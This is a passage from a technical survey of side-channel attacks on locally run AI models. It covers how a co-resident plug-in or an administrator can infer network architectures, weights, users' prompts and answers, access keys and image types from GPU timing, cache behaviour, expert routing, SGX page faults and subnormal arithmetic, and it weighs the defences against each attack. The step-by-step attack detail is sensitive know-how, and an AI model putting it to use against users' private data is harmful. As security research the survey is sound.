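2.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.2 milliseconds

where the last 0.2 is overhead. If the victim's turn lasts 1.8 milliseconds, the total is about 4.5. By repeating the loop, the attacker gets a list of the victim's turn lengths, and this list has a different pattern for different networks.

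The program needs only ordinary user rights and NVIDIA's standard driver. It never reads event counters, so NVIDIA's restrictions on them don't stop it. A web page could not use the method in practice, since browsers would probably remove the empty loop as useless and don't offer a suitable clock.

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 20 image networks from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families. Its average F1 score across the three cards was 94.40%. The victim's choice of images made little difference, with a score of 94.80% when the attacker had trained the classifier using the same images and 94.00% when the images were new.

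Other programs running on the chip made a large difference to how well the attack worked. On one card, the researchers ran one, two or three copies of a benchmark program in the background, and varied the number separately for the profiling phase and the attack. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Background programs during profiling | 1 during the attack | 2 during the attack | 3 during the attack |
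|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| 2 | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| 3 | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

The attack's average accuracy over all nine combinations is 73.74%. It is most accurate when the background load matches the load during profiling. In the worst case, accuracy falls to 50.16%, still well above the 5% expected from guessing randomly among 20 networks. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use NVIDIA's status tool to see how busy the chip is and adjust to it. But a laptop's load can change from one second to the next as its owner scrolls through a page or starts a video.

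A greater limitation for the example laptop is that the researchers watched networks being trained. Training repeats nearly the same steps many times, and the classifier used measurements from a full pass through 4,000 images. The owner's chatbot and transcription application run finished networks, which is called inference, and each run may last only seconds. The chip divides its time in the same way during inference, so it may well produce a usable pattern, but the 94.40% figure doesn't measure how well an attacker could read it. The method isn't limited to training, since the researchers also used it to identify which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying, with 92.84% accuracy.

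The available defences suit servers better than laptops. Some of NVIDIA's server chips can be split into separate parts that do not take turns, and NVIDIA recommended this to Kim and colleagues for sensitive work. It also told them that such leaks are hard to eliminate without significantly reducing performance. Giving every program equal time slices would hide the victim's pattern, but a program with little to do would presumably leave the chip idle for the rest of its slice. A coarser clock would reduce performance less, but attackers might find another way to measure time. A laptop owner can avoid the problem by not running untrusted programs alongside the model.

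### Profiling tools and shared memory

Two other attacks on networks running on graphics chips have high reported accuracy but assume very different access. In *EZClone* (O’Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023), the attacker runs the victim's application under nvprof, an NVIDIA tool that reports how long each operation took. The attack identified all 36 image architectures in a version of the PyTorch library with 100% accuracy. Three measurements were enough, such as the total time spent on one type of convolution. The attacker needed only one practice profile per architecture, so preparation took less than half an hour.

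By default, nvprof requires administrator rights, so the plug-in can't use it unless someone has opened the counters to all users. Keeping this default is therefore an adequate defence against the plug-in, and the only drawback is that developers need administrator rights to profile their code. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues argue that the requirement isn't a serious obstacle, because an attacker who buys the application runs it on their own machine. That is true of the laptop's owner, who can usually copy the entire network anyway.

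*Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks* (Cieslewicz, 2022) describes an attack that works with ordinary rights. It targets chips on which the main processor and the graphics unit share the same memory, as they do in phones and Apple's M-series computers. A program on the main processor copies data continuously and measures its own speed. When the graphics unit reaches a layer that moves a lot of data, the two compete for access to memory and the program slows down. The recorded speeds show how much memory traffic each layer creates.

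Cieslewicz trained a network to convert the trace into a sequence of layer types, such as convolution and pooling, much as speech recognition converts a recording into letters. On an NVIDIA Xavier development board, the network mispredicted about 5% of layers on average. It doesn't recover the layers' sizes. Cieslewicz names the iPhone as a device with this kind of shared memory, but the experiments didn't test a phone, where an attacker would also have to contend with the application sandbox and limits on background work.

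The program also has to generate enough memory traffic to be noticeable. In one demonstration it generated about 52 GB per second, which would drain a phone's battery and slow other applications. A system could weaken the signal by reserving part of the memory's capacity for each processor, but some of that capacity would be wasted whenever a processor was lightly used.

### Finding which weights are zero

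Timing can reveal something about a model's weights on hardware that handles zeros faster. Desktop processors normally don't, but Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues found in *THOR* (2025) that Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplication unit introduced in its server processors, does. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 clock cycles when the input contained no zeros, 45,953 when half of it was zeros and 38,747 when all of it was.

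The difference remained when the researchers fixed the processor's clock frequency, so the Hertzbleed effect doesn't explain it. They suspect that AMX has its own clock and some mechanism for skipping zeros.

The attacker sends the network a random input in which some entries are zero, then its opposite, with zeros and non-zeros exchanged. A non-zero entry causes extra work only if the weight it is multiplied by is also non-zero. If the secret weights are 5, 0, 3 and 0, the input 1, 0, 1, 0 takes longer than its opposite, 0, 1, 0, 1, because its non-zero entries line up with the non-zero weights. The attacker repeats this with many random pairs and records the slower input each time. The slower inputs have a non-zero entry about half the time at positions where the weight is zero, and noticeably more often where it is not.

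Dizani and colleagues found which of 64 weights were zero by sending the network chosen inputs and timing its replies. They had classified 60% of the weights correctly after 5 minutes and all of them after 50 minutes. An attacker must be able to choose the inputs and time the replies, but needs no special rights or shared cache and doesn't need to see the network's answers.

The experiment used a network with a single layer. In a deeper network, the attacker doesn't directly control the inputs to later layers, and the network's total running time would hide small differences in one part. At the experiment's rate of 64 weights in 50 minutes, an attacker would need about 6,000 years to go through a chatbot with 4 billion weights, and would learn only which weights were zero. The result is more relevant to servers than to the example laptop, whose processor probably lacks AMX.

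The timing difference was measurable only when AMX had been idle for a while. Intel could therefore fix the leak by keeping AMX active. This would not slow the network down, but Dizani and colleagues measured a 2.59% to 12.33% increase in power use. Delaying replies by a random amount would also make the attack harder, but users would wait longer for answers.

Software can also expose weights through Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips that lets a program disturb stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory. Dizani and colleagues describe DeepSteal, a 2022 attack that uses this flaw to recover part of a network's weights. The attack requires knowing the network's architecture, as Gao and colleagues point out, so an attacker might first need one of the methods above to learn it.

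### How much is a recovered architecture worth?

In a closed-world test, the correct answer is always on a short list of candidates. The TIMESLICE-SANDWICH and EZClone experiments on networks were both closed-world tests, with lists of 20 and 36. Such a classifier can't output "none of these", so it labels a network that isn't on the list as one that is. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH correctly identified 94.5% of networks on average, but if half the networks that victims ran were missing from its list, it would correctly identify at most 47% of them.

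O'Brien Weiss and colleagues argue that limiting the attack to a list of known architectures is not a serious restriction, because the list can be long and companies have good reason to use the best published architectures. They may be right about companies, but this also makes the result less valuable. An attacker who learns that a vendor uses ResNet-50 has identified a published design and still doesn't have the weights the vendor paid to train. A vendor that has invented a better architecture has more to lose, but a closed-world attack can't identify an architecture that isn't on its list.

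Cache Telepathy, GANRED and DeepTheft reconstruct the network layer by layer, so they can describe a previously unseen network, but they still rely on assumptions about what designers usually do. Cache Telepathy considers only filters up to 11 pixels wide and filter counts that are multiples of 64, and DeepTheft has a fixed list of layer types. These assumptions suit the image networks in the experiments, most of which follow designs from the 2010s. None of the main experiments in this section tested a large language model.

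Knowing the architecture helps with further attacks. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports that slightly altering an image made a network give a specific wrong answer 14.6% to 25.5% of the time when the attacker didn't know the architecture, and 75.9% of the time after the attacker had recovered it. The researchers recovered the architecture by monitoring the connections between chips, which requires physical access, but it would be equally useful to someone who had obtained it through software.

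The plug-in usually doesn't need to measure the open-weight chatbot, because it can find out which public model is running from the file's name or by querying the local server.

The transcription network is a more plausible target, because its architecture may be secret. The plug-in can roughly estimate the number of weights from the size of the encrypted file, without any side channel. To produce a working copy, the plug-in's author would have to recover the rest of the architecture, collect many recordings and the application's transcripts of them, and train a new network on this data.

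## What can a co-resident program learn about the user's prompts, images and answers?

A user's private text, such as letters to a lawyer, is a better target for a malicious plug-in than the chatbot's weights. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to recover such text using an ordinary program running on the same computer as the model, although the attacker can observe each conversation only once.

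### Steps that depend on the user's data

Most steps in a language model's computation are the same whatever the text says. The chip performs the same multiplications in the same order for "divorce" as for "holiday", so a program that observes only time and memory use learns little from these steps beyond the number of tokens.

A few steps in running a model use different parts of memory, or do different amounts of work, depending on the user's data, and a co-resident program may be able to observe the difference. Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's row in a table of numbers, and after it produces a token, another lookup turns the token's number into text. Both lookups read a different part of memory for each token. Some language models send each token through only a few of their many parts, and some image models cut a picture into more or fewer pieces depending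 on its shape.

### From a token number to a cache set

Weiss and colleagues targeted the table lookup that turns a token's number into text, which runs on the main processor even when the graphics chip runs the model. The table is in the chatbot's private memory, so the attacker uses Prime+Probe to find out which of the innermost cache's 64 sets the lookup accessed.

The set depends on the token's number r:

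c = ⌊((r × E) mod P) / B⌋ mod N

Here E is the size of a table entry, P the size of a memory page (4,096 bytes), B the size of a cache line (64 bytes) and N the number of sets (64). If each entry takes 40 bytes, the entry for token 1,234 starts 1,234 × 40 = 49,360 bytes into the table. Dividing 49,360 by 4,096 leaves a remainder of 208, and 208 / 64 = 3.25, so the token belongs to set 3. The formula assumes the table starts at the beginning of a page. If it starts elsewhere, the sets shift, but each token still belongs to a fixed set.

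Many other tokens also belong to set 3, including tokens 1,746 and 2,258, because the pattern repeats every 512 tokens (512 entries of 40 bytes fill exactly five pages). Phi-3-mini's 32,000 tokens are divided among the 64 sets, 500 to a set. Identifying one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, and a perfect reading of the cache supplies only 6.

Real readings also contain noise from other programs on the core. Weiss and colleagues reduced it by using Flush+Reload to detect when the shared library code that reads the table ran, and only then reading all 64 sets, within about 23 microseconds. In a test with 1.2 million simulated lookups, Flush+Reload detected 97.66% with no false positives. The team also tried the larger last-level cache, which would have let them work from a different core than the chatbot's, but it has too many sets to scan in the time available.

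### How a language model fills in the rest

The researchers trained a classifier to identify a token from a single reading, but it was right less than 1% of the time. They therefore sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar readings and tried to identify only the group, which worked for about 75% of new readings.

An answer then becomes a sequence of group labels, and the attacker has to choose one token from each group so that the result makes sense. Suppose three successive groups contain these words:

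- "your", "green", "seven"
- "tax", "piano", "under"
- "return", "moon", "because"

Of the 27 combinations, only "your tax return" is a likely phrase. Real groups contain hundreds of tokens and some labels are wrong, so identifying each word requires a longer stretch of text. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model, Flan-T5-XL, to translate sequences of labels into English. The model works on 32 tokens at a time and uses its reconstruction of each segment as context for the next.

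The language model's success depends on the cache readings, not just on plausible guesses. When the researchers put all the tokens in one group, so that the labels carried no information, the success rate fell to nearly zero. But the model produces fluent text even where the readings are too poor to support it, and the attacker can't easily tell which parts are correct. In one example, an answer about Yale University's medical school came back as an answer about Ohio State's, with most of the rest intact. In the letters to the lawyer, the names and amounts may matter most, and these are the hardest to infer from context.

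### How much of the text came back

The main tests used answers from UltraChat, a public collection of general chatbot conversations. Across two older computers, two software frameworks and two models, the attack recovered the meaning of 57% to 87% of full answers. The table shows how the results varied by setting for models running in llama.cpp. "First segment" means the first 32 tokens.

| Setting | Phi-3-mini, first segment | Phi-3-mini, full answer | Llama 3, first segment | Llama 3, full answer |
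|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 8th-generation Intel | 57.5% | 85.2% | 39.7% | 72.0% |
| Desktop, 11th-generation Intel | 61.6% | 87.4% | 44.5% | 74.8% |
| 13th-generation Intel | 38.4% | Not reported | 32.0% | Not reported |
| Live OpenClaw agent | 30.1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The newer processor reduced the success rate for Phi-3-mini on first segments from around 60% to 38%. Comparing 87% with 30% would overstate the decline, because the 87% is for full answers and the 30% is for first segments. Full answers score higher, probably because a longer text gives more chances to get the topic right. Weiss and colleagues point to prefetchers, circuits that load data into the cache before a program requests it, as a source of extra noise on modern chips. The attack succeeds less often against Llama 3 than against Phi-3-mini in every comparable pair because Llama 3's vocabulary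 is four times as large, so more tokens share each set.

The test in the last row is closest to real use. The researchers attacked OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a local model carry out tasks for its user, while it was answering prompts. In the other tests, they measured each token's lookup many times in isolation, then assembled held-out measurements to match existing texts. The success rate against OpenClaw was half the rate for the same model on the desktop.

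The standard for "recovered" is also generous here. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each result. For UltraChat, it was instructed to answer yes if the reconstruction captured the same topic, intent, structure, style or key points, even partially. One original answer began by explaining that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share some common symptoms. The judge counted as a success a reconstruction that began "Cyanobacteria and fungi do not always and everywhere share some common symptoms".

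Stricter measures give lower figures. In the best UltraChat setting, the attack recovered about a quarter of the full answers with at most a tenth of the text needing correction. It recovered only 0.5% of full answers exactly, compared with 18.4% of first segments. Results were often better on ChatDoctor, a collection of medical answers that tend to open with the same stock phrases. For the same reason, the standard parts of a letter drafted from a template would probably be easier to recover than the text of an unusual letter.

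### What the attack needs

The plug-in needs no administrator rights, but it does need three other things.

The attacking program must share a processor core with the chatbot, which requires simultaneous multithreading. Weiss and colleagues list 638 Intel processors with this feature, from the 6th to the 14th generation. Since the 12th generation, many Intel chips have combined fast cores with slower, more efficient ones, and only the fast cores can run two programs at once. The attack loses readings whenever the chatbot moves to a slower core. Intel left the feature out of some of its next consumer processors, and Apple's M-series chips don't have it. All the tests were on Intel machines.

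The attack also requires the chatbot's server to keep running. The researchers found that a trained attack works only on the process it was trained on, because the memory layout changes when the server restarts. By default, Ollama unloads a model that has been idle for a few minutes, which may force the attacker to start again.

Finally, the plug-in must be able to send the server its own prompts for the profiling phase. Profiling with 250 prompts that told the model to repeat chosen sequences took about six minutes and gave a success rate above 55%, but those prompts would look odd in a log. Ordinary questions gave about 53%, but took 7,650 prompts and roughly three hours. On a powerful graphics card, training took up to six hours for one reconstruction model and up to four days for the other. The attacker could do this training elsewhere, after recording the owner's conversation, so only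 the profiling has to happen while the same server is running.

The method recovers answers but not prompts, though a chatbot's draft of a letter contains most of what the owner told the chatbot. The transcription application is better protected because the plug-in can't easily profile it unless it accepts recordings from other programs.

### Watching the other table

The lookup at the start of the process leaks much more per token. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and stores the embeddings in a table with one row per token. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model stored at 8 bits per weight, a row takes about 4 KB, or more than 60 cache lines. Two tokens therefore never share all their lines, and an attacker who can use Flush+Reload on the table can identify a token exactly. The model also looks up every token of its answer in this table, because it uses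 each new token as input to compute the next.

The attacker can get the shared memory that Flush+Reload needs from the model file, which contains the embedding table. Many programs, including llama.cpp, map this file, meaning the operating system makes its contents appear directly in the program's memory. If the plug-in maps the same file, both programs share the same physical copy. The plug-in only needs permission to read the file, which programs running under the owner's account often have.

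Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, repeatedly checked the cache for each token on a list in turn while a Llama model ran on an NVIDIA graphics card. The main difficulty was choosing the length of the list. The attacker misses every token that isn't on it, but a longer list means checking each token less often, and the evidence that the model used a token may leave the cache between checks. A list of about 200 tokens worked best.

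With a list of this length, they recovered up to 40% of the tokens in ordinary English answers from a single observation. They had filled the list with the most frequent English words, such as "and", "the" and "it", so the missing tokens would include most of the unusual words, which usually reveal more about the subject.

Random passwords and access keys were easier to recover because they consist of a limited set of short fragments, called tokens. Adiletta and Sunar used a common key format of 32 random digits and letters. The 250 most frequent tokens make up 86.3% of such a key on average, but the chance that they include every token in a given key is 1.4%. A single observation typically revealed 80% to 90% of a key. To get the rest, the attacker changed the list of tokens to watch for each time the key appeared again. Recovering the complete key took 18 appearances with a list of 200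 tokens and 9 with a list of 400.

In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the DeepTheft group) monitored the whole vocabulary. A local model produces tokens at a steady rate. In one of their examples the rate is about 100 a second, so a genuine reading should appear about every 10 milliseconds. If 20 milliseconds pass without one, the attacker has probably missed a token, and an extra reading between two expected ones is probably noise. They trained a language model to repair the text using both the words and their timing.

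Prompts are harder to recover than answers because the model processes all of a prompt's tokens together. The attacker gets the words but not their order, so can't distinguish "A chased B" from "B chased A". A second language model puts the words in order, using the recovered answer as a guide.

The recovered answers had an average character-level similarity of 94.8% to the originals, and the recovered prompts 82.7%. For prompts of around 200 tokens, the similarity was only 32% to 34%. The researchers also measured similarity of meaning. They asked 100 people whether reconstructed sentences exposed the private content of the originals, and used the replies to set a threshold for success. By this measure, the attack still revealed the content of 99.9% of prompts.

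This threshold is too easy to meet to show how much the cache readings help recover prompts, because anyone who has read the answer can usually guess what the question was about. In a separate test, the researchers gave the second model only the recovered answer, without any cache readings from the prompt. It still passed the threshold 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% with them. The readings helped recover the wording, raising the character-level similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%.

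### Is the embedding table on the right chip?

These attacks work only if the main processor does the embedding lookup. Weiss and colleagues argue that this is a serious limitation, because a model that fits entirely on the graphics chip keeps its embedding table there too. But Gao, Hu and colleagues state that the main local frameworks leave this lookup to the main processor by default, because it takes very little calculation.

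The measurements support Gao, Hu and colleagues, who tested ten frameworks at their default settings, including LM Studio, Ollama, llama.cpp and GPT4All. All ten leaked when the model ran on the main processor, and nine still leaked with a graphics card. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which does the lookup on the card. These results might also explain why *Spill The Beans* worked. Adiletta and Sunar used llama.cpp, so the table may never have left the main processor. They suspected instead that NVIDIA's unified memory, which lets both chips use the same data, had kept a copy of the table within the attacker's reach.

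Weiss and colleagues also call shared model data "special", meaning that most installations don't have it. But sharing may be normal on the example laptop, because llama.cpp maps the model file by default and the plug-in can probably open it. If so, the embedding attack is more dangerous than the detokenization attack. The attacker doesn't need to share a core with the chatbot or send it any prompts. The attack recovers the exact tokens, and it worked on three recent Intel desktop processors. The detokenization attack matters more where the plug-in can't read the model file or the framework makes a private copy.

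### Models that use only some of their parts

Mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral, Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, contain many small networks called experts. A router selects a few experts to process each token. This saves a lot of computation, but it also means that which experts run depends on the token.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, mainly studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, whose router picks 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. There are about 75 million ways to choose 6 from 64, so even one layer's choice could say a lot about a token. While the model writes its answer, it handles one token at a time, and an attacker who sees the choices can try to match them to tokens. The prompt's tokens go through together, so the attacker sees only how many of them each expert received:

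Lᵢ = Σₜ Sᵢ,ₜ

where Sᵢ,ₜ is 1 if token t went to expert i, and 0 otherwise. These totals still reflect the subject. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 received clearly different numbers of tokens for prompts about the common cold and about haemophilia. For liver cancer and colon cancer, 85 did.

On the main processor, Ding and colleagues estimated the totals from how long each expert ran, which they read from changes in the caches. To find out which experts handled a token of the answer, they moved one memory page of each expert to disk, waited for the model to produce the token, and timed how quickly each page came back. On a graphics chip, they used event counters for the totals and a small cache of memory addresses to find out which experts handled each token. They report identifying private details in medical prompts with 99.8% success and recovering 92.8% of the tokens in answers.

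The first figure comes from a closed-world test on synthetic medical records, in which the attacker chose the patient's illness from a list of 116. The access requirements are also demanding. Ding and colleagues describe the shared memory as a common software library, but their method times access to pages that hold the experts' own data. Sharing a library's code doesn't automatically share those pages. They also write that reading the graphics chip's counters needs no administrator rights, although NVIDIA's driver now restricts detailed counters by default.

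The table compares what the four attacks assume.

| | Memory shared with the victim | Where the model runs | Architecture | Other requirements | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Library code only | Either chip | Any language model | Same core, long-lived server, own prompts | Answers |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Model file | Either chip, if the embedding table is in the main processor's memory | Any language model | A short list of likely tokens | Part of the answer |
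| Gao, Hu and colleagues | Model file | Either chip, if the main processor does the embedding lookup | Any language model | None beyond ordinary rights | Answers and prompts |
| Ding and colleagues, main processor | Experts' memory pages | Main processor | Mixture of experts | Same core, practice runs on the same model | Details of prompts, answers |
| Ding and colleagues, graphics chip | Model library | Graphics chip | Mixture of experts | Event counters, practice runs on the same model | Details of prompts, answers |

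*SLAC* (2026) describes an attack on Apple's chips, where the main processor and the graphics unit share a large cache. An ordinary program on the main processor could observe a language model running on the graphics unit, and recovered up to 94.8% of the keywords in prompts and up to 88.9% of the answers. Apple laptops lack simultaneous multithreading, but this attack works without it. The experiment used TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, which are much smaller than the models in the chatbots people normally use.

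*SparLeak* (2026) targets models that save time by using only some of the earlier tokens to compute the next one. Which tokens they skip depends on the text. The attacker has to practise on known answers first, and chooses each token from a limited set prepared in advance, which is easier than recovering arbitrary text.

### The shape of a picture

The owner might also show pictures to a local model, such as a photograph of a contract or a medical scan. Older image models resized every picture to the same square, so each took about the same time. Newer ones preserve more detail by cutting the picture into a grid of m × n pieces that suits its shape, and adding a reduced view of the whole. The number of pieces to process is

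N = (m × n) + 1

A portrait picture with a 1 × 2 grid has three pieces, and a square one with a 2 × 2 grid has five.

Hadad and Guri measured how long LLaVA-NeXT, one of the newer models that split pictures into pieces, took to process pictures on an Intel Core i7-13700. Portrait and landscape pictures took about 48 seconds, and square ones took about 110. The two groups' times never overlapped, so a program that can see when the processor is busy could separate them without error. It couldn't distinguish portrait from landscape, because both produce three pieces.

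These times came from the model's own log, which a plug-in may not be able to read. This probably makes little difference, because the timed phase took up more than 95% of the total and a gap of a minute is easy to notice. Qwen2-VL, a second model with flexible grids, took about 60% longer for square pictures, while an older model with a fixed size showed almost no difference. The leak therefore comes from the flexible-grid design rather than one program's code. On a laptop that processes pictures much faster, the gap would be smaller, and the attacker would have to find the start and end of each job more precisely.

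Shape alone says little. A square picture could be a scan, a diagram or a holiday snapshot.

### The type of a picture

Hadad and Guri then counted cache misses to find out what kind of picture the model was processing. They generated 250 images in each of several categories. For pictures of the same size, random noise caused an average of 16.9 billion misses, a document 17.6 billion and an imitation X-ray 17.9 billion. The run times differed by less than 3%, so they were little help in telling the categories apart.

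Sorting images into four classes by run time and cache misses together gave the correct class 84% of the time.

| Class | Shape | Share correctly identified | Share of answers naming this class that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical report | Portrait | 73% | 92% |
| Chest X-ray | Portrait | 93% | 78% |
| Encrypted data | Square | 100% | 79% |
| Technical schematic | Square | 67% | 100% |

The researchers made the images in two of the four classes portrait and those in the other two square. Run time alone therefore narrows the choice to two classes, and guessing between them would be right half the time. Using cache misses as well raised the accuracy to 84%. If X-rays and reports had come in both shapes, as they do in reality, the attack would have had to rely more on cache misses.

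The result would also be less useful if X-rays were rare, because the attack labelled 27% of medical reports as X-rays. If 5 of every 100 portrait pictures were X-rays and the other 95 were reports, the attack would correctly flag about 4.7 X-rays but also about 25.7 reports, so only 15% of its X-ray warnings would be right.

A program generated all the images, using dense patterns for the "X-rays" and sparse ones for the "reports". The experiment therefore shows that the attack can separate dense images from sparse ones, but not that it could pick out a real X-ray among the owner's photographs, many of which are also dense.

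The cache signal also depended on the machine. On an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X, noise and X-rays both caused about 4.6 billion cache misses, and the classes could not be separated. Hadad and Guri think its larger last-level cache is the reason (64 MB, against 30 MB on the Intel chip), although the two processors differ in other ways. Run times still differed on the AMD machine, at 18 seconds for portrait pictures and 29 for square ones. On the Intel machine, the gap in cache misses between noise and X-rays stayed the same when other programs kept two more cores busy. The researchers collected their data with full access to the counters, which Ubuntu blocks by default.

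### Defences for text

Turning off simultaneous multithreading stops the detokenization attack, because the plug-in can then no longer monitor the innermost cache while the chatbot uses it. It would not stop the embedding attack, which works from a different core. Weiss and colleagues, citing a hardware test from 2019, say that turning it off reduces performance by 25% to 35%. The reduction may be smaller for a chatbot that runs mainly on the graphics chip.

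A program could instead reshuffle the lookup table from time to time, which would make the attacker's profile useless. But the attacker can build a new profile in about six minutes, so the program would have to reshuffle often. Restarting the server has a similar effect but makes the owner wait while the model loads. Requiring a password for the local server would make profiling harder, as long as the plug-in couldn't find the password in a settings file.

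A more thorough solution would be to read the whole table for every token, so that the access pattern is always the same. With 32,000 entries of 40 bytes, this means reading 1.28 MB, which would take about 0.13 milliseconds at 10 GB per second, or about 1% of the time a fast local model needs for a token. It would protect only the table itself, and the program might still reveal something when it copies longer pieces of text from elsewhere in memory. This is much less attractive for the embedding table, which takes up more than 500 MB, at 4 KB for each of 128,000 tokens. Reading it at 50 GB per second would add over 10 milliseconds per token, roughly doubling the time. Adiletta and Sunar suggest uniform access of this kind, or random extra reads to confuse the attacker, and leave open whether either would be practical.

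A simpler defence against the embedding attack is to stop sharing the model file. If the chatbot loads a private copy, the plug-in has nothing to watch with Flush+Reload. Gao, Hu and colleagues found that this made loading in llama.cpp 17% slower and used about 32% more memory when two or more copies of the model were running. Someone with a single chatbot would mostly notice the slower start. The operating system must also not save memory by merging identical pages from different programs, since this would make the copy shared again.

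### Defences for pictures

An image model can hide a picture's shape by always doing the maximum amount of work. On Hadad and Guri's Intel machine, a portrait picture would then take 111 seconds instead of 49, while square pictures would take the same time as before. Delaying the answer instead would take less computation, but an attacker watching the processor's load would see when the real work stopped.

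Hadad and Guri also propose a privacy mode that resizes every picture to one fixed size, as older models did. This is fast and removes the difference in run time, but the model gets less detail, which could matter for small print in a contract. Neither method is designed to hide the cache misses, so Hadad and Guri recommend either blocking ordinary programs from reading the counters or having the operating system add memory activity, which would slow the machine and use more battery.

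## Can an enclave hide a model from the machine's administrator?

If the transcription application decrypted its network only inside an enclave, the laptop's owner would have to infer the network from measurements instead of copying it from memory. The owner is much better placed to do this than the plug-in, because an administrator controls the operating system around the enclave. Researchers have used this control to recover the architectures of small image networks and some of the weights of even smaller networks.

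### What SGX hides and what it leaves to the administrator

Most of this research concerns Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A program using SGX places some of its code and data in an enclave, whose contents the processor encrypts in main memory. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the enclave's code. The vendor's server sends the model's decryption key only after checking this statement. This check is called remote attestation.

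The operating system still manages the enclave much like any other program. It decides when the enclave runs and on which core. It handles interrupts, which are signals, such as those from a timer, that make the processor pause its current work. It also maintains the page tables, which record where each 4 KB block of memory, called a page, is stored. SGX hides what a page contains, but not that the enclave has used it.

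An administrator can mark one of the enclave's pages as unavailable. When the enclave next tries to use that page, the processor stops running the enclave and hands control to the operating system, so the administrator learns of the attempt. This signal is less noisy than cache timings because the stop either happens or doesn't. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to a 2015 attack that extracted text and images from enclaves.

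Page accesses alone give a coarse picture. One page can hold several functions, or 1,024 weights of 32 bits each. If a loop stays within one page of code and one page of data, the administrator can't tell whether it ran 10 times or 1,000.

Single-stepping removes this limit. SGX-Step, a free research tool, sets the processor's timer so that an interrupt arrives after the enclave completes one instruction. The administrator's software notes which pages the enclave used, resets the timer and lets the enclave continue. Sometimes the interrupt arrives too early and the enclave makes no progress, but a marker in the page tables reveals this. The administrator gets a list of the pages the enclave used and the exact number of instructions it ran on each visit.

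According to *Obelix* (2025), makers of enclaves generally treat most side channels as outside their responsibility. Intel leaves it to developers to write enclave code whose branches and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Developers of encryption libraries are used to writing code this way, but developers of machine-learning libraries mostly aim for speed.

### Multiplications that slow down for tiny numbers

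Desktop processors normally take the same time for every multiplication, but multiplications involving extremely small numbers can take longer. The usual 32-bit format stores numbers down to about 1.1755 × 10⁻³⁸ in its normal form and smaller ones in a special form called subnormal. Programs rarely produce subnormal numbers, so many processors have no fast circuit for them and use a slower internal routine.

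Gongye, Fei and Wahl (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*, measured this on an Intel i7-7700 desktop processor. A multiplication with a subnormal result took 124 clock cycles, compared with 10 for an ordinary one. An attacker who controls the input a can look for the value at which the time jumps. At that point the product of the input and the secret weight w has just reached the boundary, so

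|w| = 1.1755 × 10⁻³⁸ / a

Suppose the secret weight is 0.0125. An input of 9.5 × 10⁻³⁷ gives a product of 1.1875 × 10⁻³⁸, which is normal, and the multiplication takes 10 cycles. An input of 9.4 × 10⁻³⁷ gives a product of 1.1750 × 10⁻³⁸, which is subnormal, and the multiplication takes 124 cycles. The weight must therefore lie between 0.01237 and 0.01251. The attacker then tries an input halfway between the two, which halves the range. Ten such steps narrow the range to a width of about 0.0000001.

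Gongye and colleagues assume that the attacker can time only a whole layer, not a single multiplication. The attacker therefore sets all inputs but one to zero. In a layer of 50 neurons, the remaining input is multiplied by 50 weights, one for each neuron. As the attacker lowers the input, the products become subnormal one after another, and each adds 114 cycles to the layer's time. The 50 jumps give the sizes of the 50 weights, but not which neuron each belongs to. To match weights to neurons, the attacker uses two inputs at once and looks for slow additions, which also occur near the subnormal boundary. The attacker then works out the remaining signs and the biases by watching when the network's output changes.

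The attack took less than an hour on a network that recognised handwritten digits. The network had about 42,000 weights and was fully connected, meaning that every neuron received all the outputs of the previous layer. The copy classified 96.04% of test images correctly, the same as the original.

The attacker in this experiment knew the number of layers and neurons, saw the network's output, and could submit any number as an input. An application that accepts only ordinary pictures, with brightness values from 0 to 255, would not let an attacker enter 10⁻³⁷. The attacker also needed a precise time for each layer. Gongye and colleagues assumed that cache measurements or a power trace could supply it, but did not demonstrate this step. Spielman and colleagues point out that Gongye and colleagues don't specify whether the attack works on widely used machine-learning libraries.

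### Do newer processors still leak in this way?

Dizani and colleagues checked for this leak in AMX, the matrix unit in Intel's recent server processors, and found that Intel had removed it. But AMX is a separate unit that works with shorter number formats, so their result doesn't cover the ordinary arithmetic circuits in a laptop. Gongye and colleagues saw a weaker version of the effect on an Arm Cortex-A9. The i7-7700 dates from 2017, so someone would have to measure a current laptop processor to know whether the leak remains.

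Software can prevent this leak on any of these chips. Many processors have a mode that treats subnormal numbers as zero, and Gongye and colleagues call disabling subnormals a straightforward defence that loses some accuracy. The loss would probably be negligible for most networks, because a value below 10⁻³⁸ hardly affects a sum. PyTorch offers this mode but leaves it off by default, so an application may be protected only if its developer turns it on. Many quantised models, including those in common chatbot files, do most of their multiplications with whole numbers, which have no subnormal form.

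Dizani and colleagues argue that an SGX enclave would not prevent the AMX leak from zeros described earlier, because the enclave doesn't change how AMX behaves.

### Different paths through the exponential function

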